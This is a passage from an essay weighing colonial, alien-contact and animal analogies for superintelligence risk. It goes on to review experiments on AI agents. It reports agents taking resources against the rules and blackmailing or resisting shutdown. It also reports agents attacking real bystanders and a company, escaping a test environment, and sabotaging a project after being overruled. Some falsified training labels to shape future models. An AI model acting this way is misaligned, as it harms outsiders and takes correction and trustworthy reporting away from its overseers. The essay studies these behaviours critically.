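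Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that he is very reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them well. He gives the example of a patient who says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, and then it turns out that the husband is abusing them. Alexander adds that many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and some awful things go on in Hollywood, but it doesn't follow that carbon dioxide is harmless. Silicon Valley's billionaires also took up the worry about AI only after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed it.

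Why someone holds a belief can still matter if their word is the only evidence for it. Anyone who worries about AI only because Musk does should worry less after reading Chiang. But the size of an electricity shortage at the dam wouldn't depend on the character of the person who calculated it.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was about capitalism. They pointed out that if companies are dangerous for the same reasons billionaires give for fearing AI, this doesn't show that AI is safe. Chiang's comparison may even support the resource argument, since a company has no testosterone either and can still ruin people without malice. Another reader argued that even the harmless mathematician would turn your atoms into more of his brain if he cared only about proving theorems and were powerful enough.

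The philosopher Stephen Cave finds a much older source for the fear. In his 2017 Aeon essay *Intelligence*, he argues that calling somebody intelligent has always been a judgement on what that person may do. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people with more reason are natural masters and people who lack it are natural slaves. This suited European colonisers, who ranked the peoples they conquered as less intelligent and so unfit to govern themselves or their land. Some Victorians even justified the destruction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians by claiming that such peoples had added nothing to human knowledge.

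According to Cave, a society that has long believed the cleverest should rule will naturally fear a machine cleverer than itself. He thinks this may also explain why affluent white men have been the most vocal in the debate about superintelligence, since claims of superior intelligence have justified their position for centuries and they have the most to lose.

Though Cave doesn't claim that this history makes the fear groundless, it undermines one version of the colonial analogy, in which Europeans won because they were more intelligent and a more intelligent AI will therefore beat us. The conquerors themselves explained their victories this way, which flattered them. Historians explain the conquests by steel, ships, horses, practice, disease and local allies, none of which required the Spaniards to be cleverer than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo's argument about small forces still works if we put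 it in terms of weapons, planning and allies, but we shouldn't treat colonial history as a series of experiments on differences in intelligence.

Some scholars keep the colonial comparison but cast people as the colonisers. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, liken technology companies to the metropoles from which empires governed, with consumers and the rest of society at the periphery. They draw on theories in which data is the raw material that companies extract. This comparison doesn't read human motives into machines, because the motives it describes belong to people. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby also locates the danger in people. In a 2015 essay reproduced by UC Santa Barbara (2023), he writes that we project "primate dominance dramas" onto AI, while the foreseeable threat comes from humans who use it to win conflicts. That threat is real, but it doesn't rule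 out a threat from AI itself, since a government that builds an AI to defeat its enemies could also lose control of it.

### Prejudice against minds unlike ours

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that fear of AI is largely the ordinary preference for one's own kind over outsiders. He regards AI systems as a sort of descendant, and points out that our biological descendants may also develop values we would find strange.

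Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) offers a possible psychological explanation for the fear of AI. To someone living among hostile groups, the tracks of twenty strangers are more frightening than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon is more frightening than a fishing pole. So people learned to fear outsiders who seemed capable, and a powerful AI is an extremely capable outsider. The essay cites aliens and ghosts as evidence that this bias extends to minds that aren't human, since people can imagine that either means harm without ever having met one.

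People probably bring this bias to AI. But those who use the colonial analogy base their warning on humans who conquered other humans. Someone who objects as strongly to conquest by Cortés as to conquest by a machine isn't showing prejudice against machines. A shortage of electricity would also persist even if residents welcomed AI.

Partiality matters more to the question of whether it would be bad for AI systems to replace humanity. Somebody who shares Hanson's outlook might ask why, if the AI systems went on to live rich and interesting lives, this would be worse than one generation giving way to the next. One answer is that children don't usually take away what their parents need to survive. People may be biased when they doubt that an AI's life could be worth as much as theirs, but they can want to stay alive without being biased against machines.

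Partiality could also be a reason to fear AI. Many colonists thought the welfare of outsiders counted for little, and an AI that favoured its own kind might think the same of human welfare.

### Does an AI do anything without a prompt?

The critic who objected to the comparison with "guns against sticks" argues that a conqueror has goals of his own, while an AI produces nothing until somebody prompts it. The critic adds that even people can lose all motivation when they are depressed, and that an AI has no mechanism for generating motivation at all. Baumeister (2015) similarly argues in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* that living things care what happens because life seeks to sustain itself, but a computer is a tool and doesn't care whether it survives.

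That fits a chatbot that answers a question and stops reasonably well, but it is a poor description of an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by choosing each action based on what the last one achieved. Yudkowsky gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 safety tests of its model o1, in which testers asked o1 to break into another program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a fault in the test, the other program never started, which should have made the task impossible. So o1 scanned the network and found that a second mistake had left the controls of the testers' own system open. It tried briefly to repair the broken program, then started a new copy with a command that printed the hidden text.

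A person gave o1 its goal, but nobody told it to take that route. The governor of Cuba had likewise commissioned Cortés to explore and trade, and he conquered an empire instead. Unlike Cortés, who changed his goal, o1 kept the one it was given and only found an unexpected way to reach it. But an agent with an open-ended job could come into conflict with the valley's residents without changing its goal.

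The critic is right that people sometimes read motives into behavior that came from a machine's instructions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told about a chatbot trying to escape being shut down. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and had given it an email explaining that its replacement would threaten that aim. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself. When the writer asked Hinton about this, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would see a need to survive. That is the instrumental argument, and it may well be right, but it doesn't show that a machine wants to survive "like we do".

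The critic prefers to compare AI with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people bred by using a powerful drug carelessly. The comparison is good, but it weakens the critic's case, because bacteria feed on a patient without having plans or being prompted.

Matthew Butterick reaches a similar conclusion in *Domination*. He expects a dominant AI to feel no more about people than a tornado feels about houses, and assurances that AI systems have no interest in taking over don't comfort him. He also thinks that picturing AI in human form makes people watch for familiar dangers. A gorilla asked ten million years ago to imagine a human would have got a few things right but missed the most important ones. Similarly, someone watching for an AI that behaves like Cortés might miss one that behaves more like an advertising network.

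### The conquerors who objected

Most critics worry that comparing AI to humans makes it look too dangerous. The comparison could also make AI look too safe, because some conquerors had scruples that an AI might lack.

In 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, told the Spanish colonists of Hispaniola in a sermon that they were living in mortal sin because of how they treated the Taíno. Bartolomé de las Casas, a priest who had Taíno workers, gave them up a few years later and spent the next half-century campaigning against the conquest. He helped persuade the king to issue the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of native people and would have gradually ended the colonists' right to their labour. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the king withdrew the part they hated most.

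In 1550 the king ordered a halt to new conquests while Las Casas and the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda debated whether such conquests were just. Sepúlveda relied on Aristotle's theory that some people are slaves by nature. Las Casas answered that the peoples of the Americas were fully rational and that nobody had a right to make war on them. The judges never published a verdict.

Las Casas didn't stop the conquest, and the forced labour at Potosí began after his death. But he won some legal protections, because he could appeal to a king and to a religion that the colonists claimed to share. The king also had a selfish reason to listen, since he didn't want the colonists to become too powerful.

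There might be no dissenter like Las Casas among the AIs. If a million copies of one system ran the valley's data centres and one copy saw nothing wrong with removing the residents, the others would probably agree. Witnessing massacres helped to change Las Casas's mind, but an AI that gave people's welfare no weight could watch the same events, learn facts such as how long they took, and still see nothing wrong with them.

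Someone who expects humanity, like some colonized peoples, to survive on reserves, win lawsuits and eventually receive an apology is also reading human motives into a machine. The New Zealand governments that compensated Māori and the American courts that awarded money to the Sioux belonged to societies in which many people had come to feel ashamed of how their countries had treated these peoples.

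### What an AI could learn from human writing

Pinker, Shermer, Zador and LeCun all published these arguments before ChatGPT. Shermer relied on the fact that nobody had designed jealousy or revenge into a computer. But developers don't directly design most of a language model's behaviour. They train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. A model that has learned something about how jealous people talk and act will be better at predicting a jealous husband's next line in a novel.

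The collection is likely to include conquerors' letters, revenge tragedies and many stories about computers that turn on their makers. Developers then train the model further to behave like a helpful assistant, but this may not remove everything else it has learned. If a situation resembles the start of a familiar story, the model might continue that story. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* imagines humanity subdued by a machine built from data that human minds produced. But that data would also include the writings of Las Casas, and Christiano's hope for slightly kind AI systems rests partly on their learning from kind people.

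A model that can imitate jealousy may not feel any, but that doesn't matter much for the resource argument. If the model has access to real resources and consistently acts as a jealous person would, it could still take those resources from people.

AI systems might also acquire such habits through trial and error. In Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, the journalist Robert Wright tells Shermer that deep learning resembles evolution in an important way, because neural networks find solutions for themselves and sometimes recreate abilities that natural selection built into brains. Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of tasks and reward it for finishing them. If it finishes more when it keeps spare money and computing time, training could give it a general habit of keeping resources, even though nobody intended this and the agent never had to reproduce.

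*The Selfish Machine*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the urge to dominate to natural selection rather than intelligence. On that view, whether AI systems would seek to dominate depends largely on whether they go through anything similar. Hendrycks expects them to, because companies will copy the systems that earn the most. But people choose which systems to copy, much as they chose which descendants of wolves to keep, and most dogs are gentler than wolves. The comparison is encouraging as long as developers can see what they are selecting, but an AI that behaves well only during tests may be harder to spot than a puppy that bites.

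### What sets an AI apart from a conquistador

Developers make an AI and can, to some extent, test how it behaves when given simulated chances to seize power, then keep retraining it until it prefers to cooperate. They can also refuse to release it if they dislike the results. No colonised society had this advantage. The Aztecs, for example, had no part in making the Spaniards and couldn't examine Cortés or change his aims before he landed. People could lose the advantage if their training methods don't produce the goals they intend, or if a company in a hurry skips the tests.

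An AI can also copy itself. Cortés started with a few hundred men and had to wait for ships to bring more Spaniards, while an AI with access to enough computers could make a million trained copies of itself within hours. In *Does AI Dream of Domination?*, the blogger iexarchos argues that a system able to replicate endlessly would not need fear, and might lose some of its copies as calmly as a chess player sacrifices a pawn. Such an AI would have little reason to stop people from switching off one machine, but it would still have a reason to stop them from deleting or retraining every copy.

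Copies of an AI might be more united than Pizarro's men, who fought a civil war over what they had conquered, but this depends on the copies' goal. They can work together if they all want as many digits of pi as possible to exist, but they are rivals from the start if each wants to be the one that calculates the most digits. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one may defeat them all.

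Finally, unlike an AI, the conquistadors had a homeland. Spain sent them ships and reinforcements, and gave them somewhere to go if they failed. Its king could also call them back, and Las Casas crossed the Atlantic repeatedly to lobby him. An AI's data centres would stand among the people it was competing with, who could cut the cables much more easily than the Aztecs could have blockaded Seville. But those people would have no king to appeal to, and the AI would have no home to return to. Perry sailed away after signing his treaty with Japan, whereas an AI that made peace with the valley's residents would still need the dam's electricity.

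## How much can an argument from historical contact prove?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), no one has found an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. Counting the ways an AI resembles Cortés and subtracting the ways it doesn't can't settle whether the colonial analogy is good, because many resemblances are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines, but the fact that white swans gather in flocks is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

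### How philosophers assess an analogy

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, with the familiar case on the left and the case in question on the right. One of the encyclopedia's examples is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reading across the columns shows whether each feature is a known similarity, a known difference or an unknown, a division that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. Reading down a column shows how the features of one case relate to each other. Hesse required these relations to be causal, and Reid never showed that having a moon helped to produce life on Earth.

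Paul Bartha, a more recent philosopher of science, starts with that relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the familiar case, which in a historical argument normally means that they helped cause it. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, so the analogy fails if something the outcome depended on is missing there.

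A resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life because cold makes life harder. Similarly, an AI that relied on people for its electricity would be more like Cortés's men, who relied on Tenochtitlan for food, than an AI that didn't, but it would probably be less dangerous.

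The table applies both tests to colonisation that ended in dispossession.

| Feature of the colonial case | Did it help cause dispossession? | Would it hold for a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomers had better technology or more experience | Yes, often with local allies | Similar, at least in planning and invention |
| They wanted the land itself | Yes | Unknown |
| They could do without the inhabitants' work | Yes | Unknown |
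| They brought new diseases | In some places | Different |
| The inhabitants had no say in what the newcomers wanted | Yes | Different, if training works |
| The newcomers needed air, water and a mild climate | No, this limited the damage | Different |

The difference over disease doesn't ruin the analogy, because Chile's late conquest of the Mapuche shows that dispossession didn't always depend on epidemics. The difference over training is much more serious. If developers can reliably give an AI the aims they intend, the AI case lacks something that colonial dispossession depended on, and Bartha's second condition fails. This difference disappears if developers can't reliably do that.

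The main difficulty is that we don't know whether an AI would want what people occupy, or whether it could do without their work. The resource argument is meant to answer these two questions, so anyone who answers them by pointing to the settlers in Australia has assumed the conclusion.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks a good analogy always depends on some fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the Moon had mountains, because on the Earth the rising sun lights the peaks first. He was right because light and shadow work the same way in both places. The corresponding fact for the colonial analogy might be that anyone who wants land, doesn't need the people on it and can easily remove them will usually do so. Colonial history is good evidence that human settlers behave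 this way. To extend the rule to machines, we need to know about a machine's goals and alternatives, and once we know those, colonial history adds little to the argument.

### The older argument about aliens

Scientists involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) were arguing about Columbus long before chatbots became a widespread concern. NASA began a radio survey for alien signals on 12 October 1992, exactly 500 years after Columbus landed in the Americas. *Imaginative Cosmos*, by the historian Rebecca Charbonneau, quotes a scientist who celebrated by comparing the search to sailing the high seas. Eighteen years later, Stephen Hawking used Columbus as a warning, with the people already living in the Americas in mind.

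NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* records the advice of a group, mostly historians, who wanted NASA to study historical analogies as rough guides rather than precise predictors. They preferred cases where ideas passed between cultures over cases where people physically met. That preference makes sense for a planet fifty light years away, since a message and its reply would take a century and no soldiers could travel with them. It is less helpful for an AI whose data centres are on Earth, beside a dam that people also use.

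In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning observed that SETI scientists were more likely than scholars of human societies to argue from a single culture instead of comparing many. She also found some circular reasoning in scientists' graphs of human history. An author might start with a curve in mind, choose the events that fit, dismiss the others as noise and then present the graph as proof.

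Denning suggested that the scientists could reasonably make bold guesses about aliens because a successful search would test those guesses. Historians rarely get such a test, so they have to reason more cautiously from their data. People who make predictions about superintelligence would do better to be as cautious as the historians, because a decisive test might come too late for anyone to learn from it.

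In *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), Denning asked whether past encounters could provide useful data about contact with aliens or were "suitable only for rhetorical emphasis". In an interview excerpted in *What First Contact Would Really Mean* (2012), she said that the standard model of Columbus or Cortés made her want to roll her eyes, because historians had revised most of these famous cases in the previous thirty or forty years. Her objection is strong against the view that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire by themselves, but weaker against Hawking's pessimism, because the peoples of the Americas lost their land in the revised histories too.

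One response is to choose a better case. Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat, has used the American encounter with Japan to think about meeting a civilisation that isn't vastly ahead of ours. That may be the right precedent for such a meeting, but we would need to know how far ahead the other civilisation is before choosing it.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) complained that earlier writers had tended to imagine one scenario that reflected their own hopes or fears, so in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* they listed as many outcomes as they could. In their beneficial scenarios, aliens might help to cure diseases or just prove that we aren't alone. In the neutral ones, we might never notice the aliens, or might find them dull. The harmful ones include aliens conquering us, infecting us or crushing us by accident. In another harmful scenario,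 aliens who mean well lose control of an AI, which then destroys humanity while pursuing some goal of its own.

Baum and colleagues list more harmful scenarios than any other kind, but they warn that this doesn't make harm likely. A list can be long because it splits one kind of event into many cases. They give no probabilities and conclude that nobody should assume any particular scenario before contact occurs.

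They do offer some reasons for hope. If civilisations could keep growing exponentially across the galaxy, we would probably have seen one by now, so any that survive may have learned to grow sustainably. They admit an exception for aliens who expand as fast as they sustainably can, and who would probably use up the Earth. This reasoning gives little comfort about AI in any case, because a machine that grew too fast to last a million years could still ruin the valley in ten.

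They also report, as a reason for hope, the suggestion that advanced aliens wouldn't enslave us because they would already have machines to do their work. If the same is true of AI, we have less reason to fear forced labour of the kind the Spanish imposed at Potosí. But we have more reason to fear a repeat of what happened in Australia, because an AI that doesn't need workers has one less reason to keep people around.

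### Gorillas, ants, immigrants and mothers

Our treatment of other apes is another possible model for how a superintelligence would treat us. In a 1999 article that Baum and colleagues quote, Jared Diamond warned that aliens might treat us as we have treated unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, and "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us". Stuart Russell uses gorillas to make a narrower point about AI, that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that has nothing against it. Even this comparison looks different depending on the date. Hunting and the loss of their forests had reduced the mountain gorillas to about 620 by 1989. People have since protected them, and there are now more than 1,000, although humans still decide where the park boundary runs.

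Other animals have different relations with people. In parts of Africa, a bird called the honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. Biologists call this mutualism, because both sides benefit. The partnership has faded where people can easily buy sugar, much as an AI might stop trading with people once it found a cheaper substitute. Many mammals that live near people avoid them by becoming more active at night, which works only if people are less active then. Sometimes neither side does anything to the other. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens might pass us as a diver passes a sea anemone, perhaps pausing to take a photograph.

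In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans loyal to them. In one version, the humans love killing anteaters for the ants, so they breed vast numbers of anteaters to kill. In another, the humans are only allowed to take actions that ants can recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer.

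Conitzer concludes that giving sensible instructions to a superintelligence would be very hard, because it would have options that people couldn't conceive of. He doesn't conclude that it would be hostile, and his argument couldn't show this, because it assumes that the humans in his comparison with ants are loyal. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, for example because people will make AI, whereas ants didn't make humans. He is right that this doesn't matter for his purpose, since he is asking what successful control would look like, not how to achieve it.

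The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI systems to immigrants who may take people's jobs, change their culture and have doubtful political loyalties. This comparison suggests a long period of disruption, and is reassuring only if the hosts go on making the laws and can use them to manage the disruption. Colonists are immigrants too, and in New Zealand they outnumbered the Māori within twenty years of the Treaty of Waitangi.

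In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instincts. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. His proposal doesn't require today's AI systems to have such instincts, but mothers acquired theirs through evolution, and nobody has shown how to build a reliable equivalent. Babies also grow up, while people might depend on such an AI permanently. The roles can also be reversed. Robin Hanson treats AI systems as our descendants, which would make people the ageing parents, relying on their children's goodwill.

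| Comparison | What it takes for granted | What it leads people to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers | The AI wants the land and not the people | Removal |
| Gorillas | The AI is far more capable and mostly has other concerns | Survival at its discretion |
| Ants that align humans | The AI is loyal but beyond our understanding | Help that goes wrong or falls short |
| Mutualism | Each side needs something from the other | Cooperation while the need lasts |
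| Avoidance | There is somewhere else to go | Separate lives |
| Indifference | The two sides barely affect each other | Little contact |
| Immigrants | People still make the laws | Disruption and political conflict |
| Mother and baby | The AI cares about people | Protection |

In each row, the expectation follows almost directly from the assumption, and the animals or people in the comparison add very little support. Ants are an especially clear example, because different writers have used them to reach different conclusions, and learning more about ants wouldn't show which conclusion fits AI. Nate Soares's builders crush ants because they want the ground, Katja Grace's householders don't hire ants because they can't talk to them, and Conitzer's humans serve ants devotedly but still let them down.

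### What history is good for

An example can refute a claim that something never happens. Graziers in Australia drove Aboriginal people off their land because they wanted pasture, which refutes the claim that a stronger party would have to hate people to drive them out. The history of the Treaty of Waitangi likewise refutes the claim that a signed treaty is enough protection. These examples don't prove that an AI would do the same, but they show that we can't rely on either general claim for reassurance.

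We can't estimate the probability of disaster from cases chosen because they ended badly. Suppose history contains 100 encounters between strong and weak societies, and either 30 or 80 of them ended in dispossession. A writer looking for thirteen disasters would find them in either case, so the collection doesn't help us decide which number is right. Somebody who collected thirteen happy endings would have the same problem. The cases aren't independent either, since Pizarro was copying Cortés.

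Even a complete and unbiased record would leave most of the work undone. Let *q* be the chance that an AI would want what people occupy and have no need of the people. Let *a* be the chance of dispossession if both are true, and *b* the chance if they aren't. The overall chance is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose historians somehow established that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, and that these figures held for machines as well as for humans. If *q* is 0.1, the chance of dispossession is 27 per cent. If *q* is 0.8, it is 76 per cent. The difference comes entirely from *q*, which we cannot learn from historical cases such as Peru.

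History can also suggest what to look for. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing new compounds as treatments for spasms when he noticed that one made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed it might also relieve pain. The curled tails didn't prove this, but they were a good reason to test the drug, first on animals and eventually on people, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller.

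The colonial record suggests several tests of this kind for AI. Researchers could check whether a system breaks an agreement once it can do so safely, whether it treats people worse once it no longer needs their help, and whether it tries to win some people over in order to defeat others. Any of these behaviors would be worrying even without the colonial analogy.

People who rely on the colonial analogy risk looking only for the dangers it leads them to expect. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so for years they searched the spectra of atoms for patterns like musical harmonics. Quantum mechanics later explained the spectra in a different way. Similarly, an AI could pass every test based on colonial history and still be dangerous in a way that colonists were not.

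## What do existing AI systems do when their goals conflict with people's?

No existing AI system is a superintelligence. But since 2025 researchers have given language models simulated jobs, budgets and computers, set up a conflict between the job and what somebody else wants, and recorded what the models do. Some conflicts with real people have also happened by accident. Only a little of this evidence concerns competition for resources. More of it concerns threats, and in the most alarming incidents the people affected were neither competitors nor threats.

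### Taking another team's credits

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office jobs on simulated computers. In one job, a cloud service needs more credits than its team has. The model can cut usage and ask for an extension, as the rules require, or it can move another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut is to tamper with controls that would shut a machine down before the work is finished.

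Each model did every job in eight versions, three times each, which makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions differed in ways that help to explain why models took the shortcut:

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
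| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |

The models took the shortcut about nine times as often when the honest route was blocked, but telling them that success was critical made no difference. In one run with the honest route blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

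This is very small-scale competition for a resource, and it fits the resource argument quite well. The models took what wasn't theirs mostly when it was useful and they had no better alternative. But even when the honest route was blocked, more than four in five runs ended without the model taking the shortcut. Some of those models may have failed to find a way around the block, so the figure doesn't measure restraint alone. The jobs were also short, and nobody really lost credits.

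Other researchers have built small simulated worlds in which models compete. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered around two energy-rich patches, where they could share or attack. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, kept exploring.

Scarcity doesn't explain everything that goes wrong in these simulations. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and abundant supplies, and found that some models committed almost no transgressions, while others committed up to 36 in a simulation even when supplies were abundant. Models can also ruin a resource they all need. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats this as a failure of coordination, and cites an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which most groups of models failed to preserve a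 renewable resource.

Models can also act generously in simulations. In *The Energy Society* (2026), everything a model writes uses up its energy, and a model that runs out stops working. When the researchers switched from a competitive to a cooperative setting, agents began donating energy to revive others, and some shut themselves down by doing so. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to survive. But all these simulations are games whose designers decided what the agents needed and whether they could attack. The results are better evidence of how models play such games than of whether a model would want a real power station.

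### Replacement and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on threats, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere placed models from several developers in fictional companies. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. The models were responding to a threat rather than competing for resources, since the engineer could stop them but wasn't using anything they needed.

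Another much-discussed test gives a model a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model learns that its next request for a problem will run a script that shuts it down. It counts as resisting if it still manages to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. A model might keep going because it treats finishing the problems as the more important instruction, without having a goal of staying switched on.

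If instrumental goals are useful for almost any task, we might expect training that rewards success to produce more of them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3, a small model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The test used InstrumentalEval, 76 prompts about evading shutdown, self-copying, deceiving people and similar behaviour, taken from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025).

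| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38% |
| Early in training on problems with checkable answers | 46% |
| Final model | 12% |

So the tendency rose and then fell well below where it began. A larger version of the model also started at 36 per cent and ended at 22. This counts against the idea that rewarding success always makes a model more inclined to seek power. But OLMo-3 was rewarded for things like solving maths and coding problems correctly, where power over anyone is useless. The test also scored written answers rather than actions, and the two AI systems that judged the answers agreed on only 69 per cent of them on average. Near the peak they agreed on 55 per cent, little better than chance.

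### Bystanders

In July 2026, during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, giving the model more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and wasn't allowed, yet it still attacked in every run when they let it continue its task. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack to its notes, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

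Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning, while working, that its target was simulated, but the reasons it gave didn't support that conclusion. Its errors all favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likeliest motive was finishing the task, though they concede that their evidence about motive is indirect. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people, although some models' answers depended on how the researchers worded the question.

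The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or fewer.

The same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored, and that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

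Hugging Face had something useful to the agents, and knowing that they weren't supposed to take it didn't stop them. Nothing in METR's explanation suggests that they wanted to rule the company, replace it or keep what it owned. They were more like a student who breaks into a school to find out how an exam is marked, though somebody who does that for a better mark might do worse for a bigger prize. The agents' goal was small, but they showed the kind of indifference that the resource argument describes.

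METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often.

### Disobeying on principle

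Some models override people even though nobody has threatened them and they have no use for anyone's resources. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent works for a fictional research team that plans to remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The agent has already objected, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Across 220 runs, eleven other models interfered secretly only once, but many of them interfered openly, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 of its 20 runs.

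Claude models were less open in a second experiment, where they labelled records of another model's behaviour. Each record showed the model refusing an instruction for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 per cent of the time. When told that the opposite label would be used in that way, it gave the wrong label 17 per cent of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 74 and 3 per cent. The records were the same in both cases, so the models were apparently choosing labels for their effect on future AI systems.

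This is a competition between a person and a model for control of the final decision. Some of the records concerned mass surveillance, and many people would sympathise with a model that refused to help with it. But a false label takes the decision away from people without their knowledge, whereas a refusal leaves them free to argue or find somebody else. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7 per cent, and the model usually declined to label the record at all.

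Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so their rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Twenty runs per model is also very few, since a model that never misbehaved in twenty runs could still misbehave around 16 per cent of the time.

In the sabotage experiment, the agents were protecting another AI system from people, which raises the question of whether models generally side with AI. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses models' choices to estimate how much they value different outcomes, including how much of one thing they would give up for another. It concludes that the models have coherent values of their own and aren't just echoing biases in their training. If so, that would support the assumption that an AI's goals are consistent enough to predict its behaviour. But Mythos 5 answered correctly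 that an attack would harm somebody and then attacked, so a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it will do with a real budget.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues, 2024) had models choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products and academic papers. The AI versions came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the models mostly preferred them. Since those versions might simply have been better written, the researchers also asked human assistants to choose without knowing who had written what. They counted a bias only where the models favoured AI text more than the humans did.

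A model loyal to itself should especially like its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which re-analyses the data, found no detectable sign of this, so a common taste in prose seems a better explanation than loyalty. The study therefore shows neither competition nor a response to a threat. People could still lose out. If AI systems did most of the buying, a shopkeeper who wrote her own descriptions might sell less than a rival who used a model, and she could be outbid for electricity, even if no AI had a goal that concerned her.

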